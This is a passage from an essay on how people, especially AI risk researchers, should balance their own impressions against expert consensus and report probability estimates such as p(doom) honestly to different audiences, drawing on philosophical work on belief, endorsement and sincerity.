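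Aird agreed about understanding and motivation, and said he had left both points out of his post to keep it short. He partly disagreed about the spread of careers, because people are good at very different things. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, thinks the greatest danger is AI escaping human control, while Bob, an engineer, thinks it is people using AI to seize power. If they respect each other's judgement, both may think it best for Alice to work on laws against seizures of power and for Bob to work on controlling AI systems. Aird also thought it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression of every question that affects their career.

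He answered the worry about crowding by saying that people should keep track of how uncertain their all-things-considered beliefs are and spread their efforts, as investors do with a portfolio. Suppose a hundred people all think there is a 60 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives soon and a 40 percent chance that it arrives late. If they all prepare for the more likely case, nobody prepares for the other. But the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the tenth. If each doubling of the number of people preparing for either case adds the same value, the best split is 60 people on early arrival and 40 on late arrival. A community with one shared credence can therefore divide its work just as widely as one in which 60 people have the impression that AI will arrive soon, 40 have the impression that it will arrive late, and everyone acts on their own impression.

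xccf replied that this works only if people can see what everyone else is doing. Someone who knows the best split but not the current one can't tell which side needs more people. xccf suggested deferring when there is an incentive to do so, such as a job offer on a problem you think less important, because whoever created the incentive may have noticed a shortage. That is a sensible rule if funders see the whole field clearly, but they may share the community's mistakes.

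xccf's other rule was to consider people's beliefs carefully but not move far towards them if their arguments don't persuade you. Some people are unconcerned about a danger because they know a good argument you haven't heard, while others have hardly thought about it because it isn't fashionable. Only the opinions of the well-informed group deserve much weight.

### Doctors, governors and committees

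A medical example in *Philosophy Without Belief*, by the philosopher Zach Barnett, helps to reconcile Aird and xccf. Holly is one of fifty doctors who both treat and research an illness. Forty-five of them think drug X works better, while Holly and four others favour drug Y. In past disagreements, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Barnett argues that Holly should give her patients X, but that it may make sense for her to research Y. The doctors may find the better drug sooner if a few of them study the less popular one, especially if people do their best research on whatever seems right to them.

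Studying Y is consistent with Holly's all-things-considered credence. She thinks Y has about a one in ten chance of being better, and she also thinks, all things considered, that somebody should investigate it. Similarly, an AI researcher might spend years on a suspected flaw in a training method that most of her colleagues consider safe, while admitting that they are probably right. She can follow Aird's norm and still do the work xccf would want her to.

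Barnett's other example is Gavin, a policy expert whose own reasoning tells him a proposal will do good. Most experts think it will do harm, and Gavin has usually been wrong when he was in the minority. If he is a governor who can enact or veto the proposal alone, he should veto it. If he sits on a committee, he should argue for it, because the others may find the mistake in his reasoning, and if they are good judges he is more likely to persuade them when he is right. If he is an ordinary voter, Barnett thinks the answer depends on the details. Gavin expects harm once he takes the other experts' views into account, but a large group of voters can be more accurate when each relies on their own judgement.

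Barnett illustrates this with a five-person team that answers logic problems by majority vote. The best member is right 90 percent of the time, the others are right 75 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The team is right about 93 percent of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, but only 90 percent if everyone copies the best member. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a paper that develops the example, uses "inclination" for something very close to an independent impression. It argues that a teammate who has seen the best member's answer should still vote for her own.

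With these figures, though, one player who copies does no harm, and the team is still right 93 percent of the time. A second copier does harm, because three identical votes then decide every question, however the other two players vote. Anyone tempted to copy can therefore tell herself that it makes no difference, which is true as long as nobody else copies.

### What to tell other people

Although Lewis defended epistemic modesty, he thought your own impression was usually the most useful figure to publish, because publishing adjusted figures leads to double counting. He thought the all-things-considered figure was usually for private use.

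*Six Roles for Inclination* describes two equally good doctors, Ash and Violet, who disagree about a diagnosis. Violet always sticks to her opinion, while Ash is humble and becomes undecided when a colleague disagrees. A patient who hears one firm "no" and one "I don't know" will conclude that the answer is probably no, although the doctors' own assessments were evenly balanced. Suppose Violet gave the diagnosis a 20 percent chance and Ash gave it 80. If Ash moves to 50 before telling the patient, and the patient averages what he hears, he gets 35 percent instead of 50. *Six Roles for Inclination* suggests that a doctor giving a second opinion may do better to report her inclination, before adjusting for her colleague's view, if the patient will weigh the two opinions equally.

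By the same reasoning, a patient who will see only one doctor needs that doctor's all-things-considered credence. Suppose an AI researcher's impression is 50 percent and her all-things-considered credence is 15 percent. Someone averaging the views of fifty researchers should ask for her impression. A neighbour who wants to know how worried to be, and who won't ask anyone else, is better off with her all-things-considered credence. Lewis's advice suits people collecting opinions, but most people who hear a p(doom) on television are more like the neighbour.

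Claire Zabel, commenting on Lewis's essay, thought it best to state both numbers, next best to state only the impression, and worst to state only the adjusted number. Most of the reasonable, intelligent people she knew had never explicitly thought about the distinction, though she suspected that many sensed they would lose something by giving only the adjusted number. She worried that calls for modesty lose their nuance and push people to publish only the adjusted number. Lewis agreed this was a risk, but thought most people in the wider world were still far from too modest. Another commenter compared the problem to herding among political pollsters, which makes the average of their polls less accurate.

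Zabel is surely right that it is best to state both numbers. When only one is stated, she prefers the impression to the adjusted figure. This makes sense within a community whose members pool their views, but the impression alone would mislead a listener who hears from just one expert.

### Does it look insincere?

A reader of Lewis's essay objected that if you publish one credence and act on another, people may think you aren't reporting your real beliefs, or that you are bad at living by them. The reader imagined a medical researcher who believes she has found a strong link between dental floss and cancer, though the rest of the dental community is unconvinced. If she announces the danger and keeps flossing, people will reasonably wonder whether she means it. They may wonder the same about someone who publicly puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50 percent and pays into a pension every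 month. She may be acting on an all-things-considered credence of 10 percent, but people who have heard only the 50 percent can't know that. The reader concluded that you must always report both numbers, or at least link to an explanation.

Philosophers have a similar problem, because they disagree about nearly everything and often respect their opponents. Barnett assumes that this disagreement makes it irrational to believe most controversial philosophical views. Philosophers who defend such views then seem either irrational or insincere. He replies that a view can be sincere without being a belief, as long as it comes from your own thinking and still seems right to you when you set aside what your colleagues think.

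In one of Barnett's examples, Basil solves a logic problem and then learns that she had taken a drug that makes people get such problems wrong at least half the time. She stops trusting her answer. But if somebody asks her to defend it, she can do so honestly, whereas defending the opposite answer might feel like playing a trick. Barnett contrasts her with a juror who has seen a video of the crime but must ignore it because the police obtained it illegally. The juror may conclude that the remaining evidence points to innocence without finding that conclusion convincing. By this standard, an independent impression of AI catastrophe is sincere if the speaker still finds the reasons for it persuasive.

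In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Will Fleisher defends a different attitude, endorsement. A researcher who endorses a theory defends it, works from it and sticks with it through setbacks, even if she thinks it is probably false. This can be rational because research goes better when some people pursue unpopular ideas. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren pursued the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when the consensus was against it, and they were right.

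Fleisher thinks sincerity means not intending to deceive. Philosophers at a conference know that speakers defend positions that others will attack, so nobody takes "this theory is correct" as a report of what the speaker believes. He separates such advocacy from statements that add to the evidence, such as the results of an experiment. Researchers expect others to take their word for such statements, so they should normally believe what they say.

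In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Rima Basu argues that research communities do better when authors believe what they argue for in print. She compares academics with journalists, since both gain by being first with something new. To illustrate the pressure to exaggerate, she cites a study of scientific abstracts in which the use of positive words such as "novel" and "groundbreaking" rose by 880 percent between 1974 and 2015. Fleisher doubts that requiring belief would help, since people with careers at stake would have a strong motive to believe things they shouldn't.

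A high p(doom) attracts more attention than a low one, so a norm that lets people publish figures they don't act on could reward them for publishing the most frightening ones. But if people may publish only what they fully believe, someone with an alarming independent impression has a motive to talk herself into trusting it so that she can publish it.

### From a seminar to a warning about extinction

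Fleisher's defence depends on listeners knowing how to take what they hear, so he limits it. He says that people should rely on their beliefs and credences, rather than on what they endorse, when they bet, do engineering or advise on public policy. A warning that AI could kill everyone is very close to policy advice. Viewers who hear a researcher give a figure on television will assume that she is telling them how likely she thinks the catastrophe is. If she gives them her impression without saying so, Fleisher's defence doesn't cover her, because they don't know the customs of a philosophy seminar.

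Fleisher knows that words meant for one audience can reach another, which he calls context collapse. He thinks the value of debate outweighs occasional confusion, and he wants philosophers to help outsiders tell a conference claim from a public statement. That seems fair when the subject is the nature of knowledge, because misunderstanding does little harm. It seems less fair for Evan Hubinger's post about human extinction, which was open to colleagues, journalists and frightened strangers alike.

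A labelled impression doesn't need this defence, however. A philosopher who says "the mind is not physical" may not believe it, but a researcher who says "I get 50 percent before I allow for the people who disagree with me" believes what she says, because she is describing her own judgement. The floss researcher could also avoid suspicion by saying that her own data point to a danger, that most experts disagree, and that she still flosses because they are probably right.

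Someone may still drop the label, as happened when Hinton's two numbers began to circulate separately. Speakers can make this less likely by putting both numbers in one sentence. If they have room for only one, they should give the public the one they act on. An expert who does this may sound almost as calm as everyone else, even if she has unusually good reasons for alarm. She can make up for this by explaining those reasons, which people can check whatever number she gives.

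Barnett's example of Gavin suggests that an expert can argue for her independent impression more freely when others can challenge her. If she is one of ten witnesses at a public hearing, she is in much the same position as a committee member, because the other nine can dispute what she says. If she is a minister's only adviser, she should base her advice on her all-things-considered credence, since that advice may settle the matter.

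### Wordings people can use

In 2019, a commenter on LessWrong suggested that forecasters could prevent cascades by explaining how they reached their figures. The commenter's example was a forecaster who gives equal weight to their own model's estimate of 25 percent and a consensus of 90 percent, for a final estimate of 57.5 percent. Listeners can change any part of this they disagree with. If they think the consensus is really 60 percent, the same method gives 42.5 percent.

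This wording leaves unclear whether the forecaster gives the model half the weight because models of that kind often fail or because the forecaster respects the people behind the consensus. Rob Bensinger's distinction between a model, a private signal and an all-things-considered belief would separate the two reasons.

Clarke's model answers include ones for people who defer, people who don't know whom to trust, and people who have done a little work. In that last answer, the speaker has put their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's framework after 30 minutes' thought and got a median of 2030, but hasn't studied her report closely enough to know whether they accept its assumptions. Listeners learn how much effort went into the figure and which part of it is Cotra's.

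A specialist on AI risk could combine these ideas in a statement like this:

> By AI catastrophe I mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control before 2100. My theory of how AI training goes wrong implies about 50 percent. Theories like mine often fail, so my own estimate is 30 percent. That estimate relies on a forecast of when AI will match human researchers, which I took from a website and haven't checked. The researchers I respect most say about 10 percent, though many of them have read the same papers I have. I give their view and mine equal weight, so I act on 20 percent.

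Few interviewers would let her finish, so she could give a shorter version, such as "I act on about 20 percent, which is lower than my own estimate of 30 because many people I respect are less worried." A headline writer who cuts this sentence short will probably keep the 20 because it comes first.

A worried reader with no view of their own could say:

> I haven't worked out the chance of an AI catastrophe myself. I worry because several people who build AI say it is 10 percent or more. I haven't examined their reasons, and I don't know how many of them reached that figure separately. When a decision depends on it, I use 10 percent, and I would change that if they changed their minds.

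This reader doesn't have to invent an impression or keep a log that could feed an anxious person's habit of checking. Someone who doesn't know whether to trust the people who build AI can leave out the last sentence and say they don't have a number. If five friends all make this statement, a listener will know they are repeating other people's estimates, not adding five of their own.
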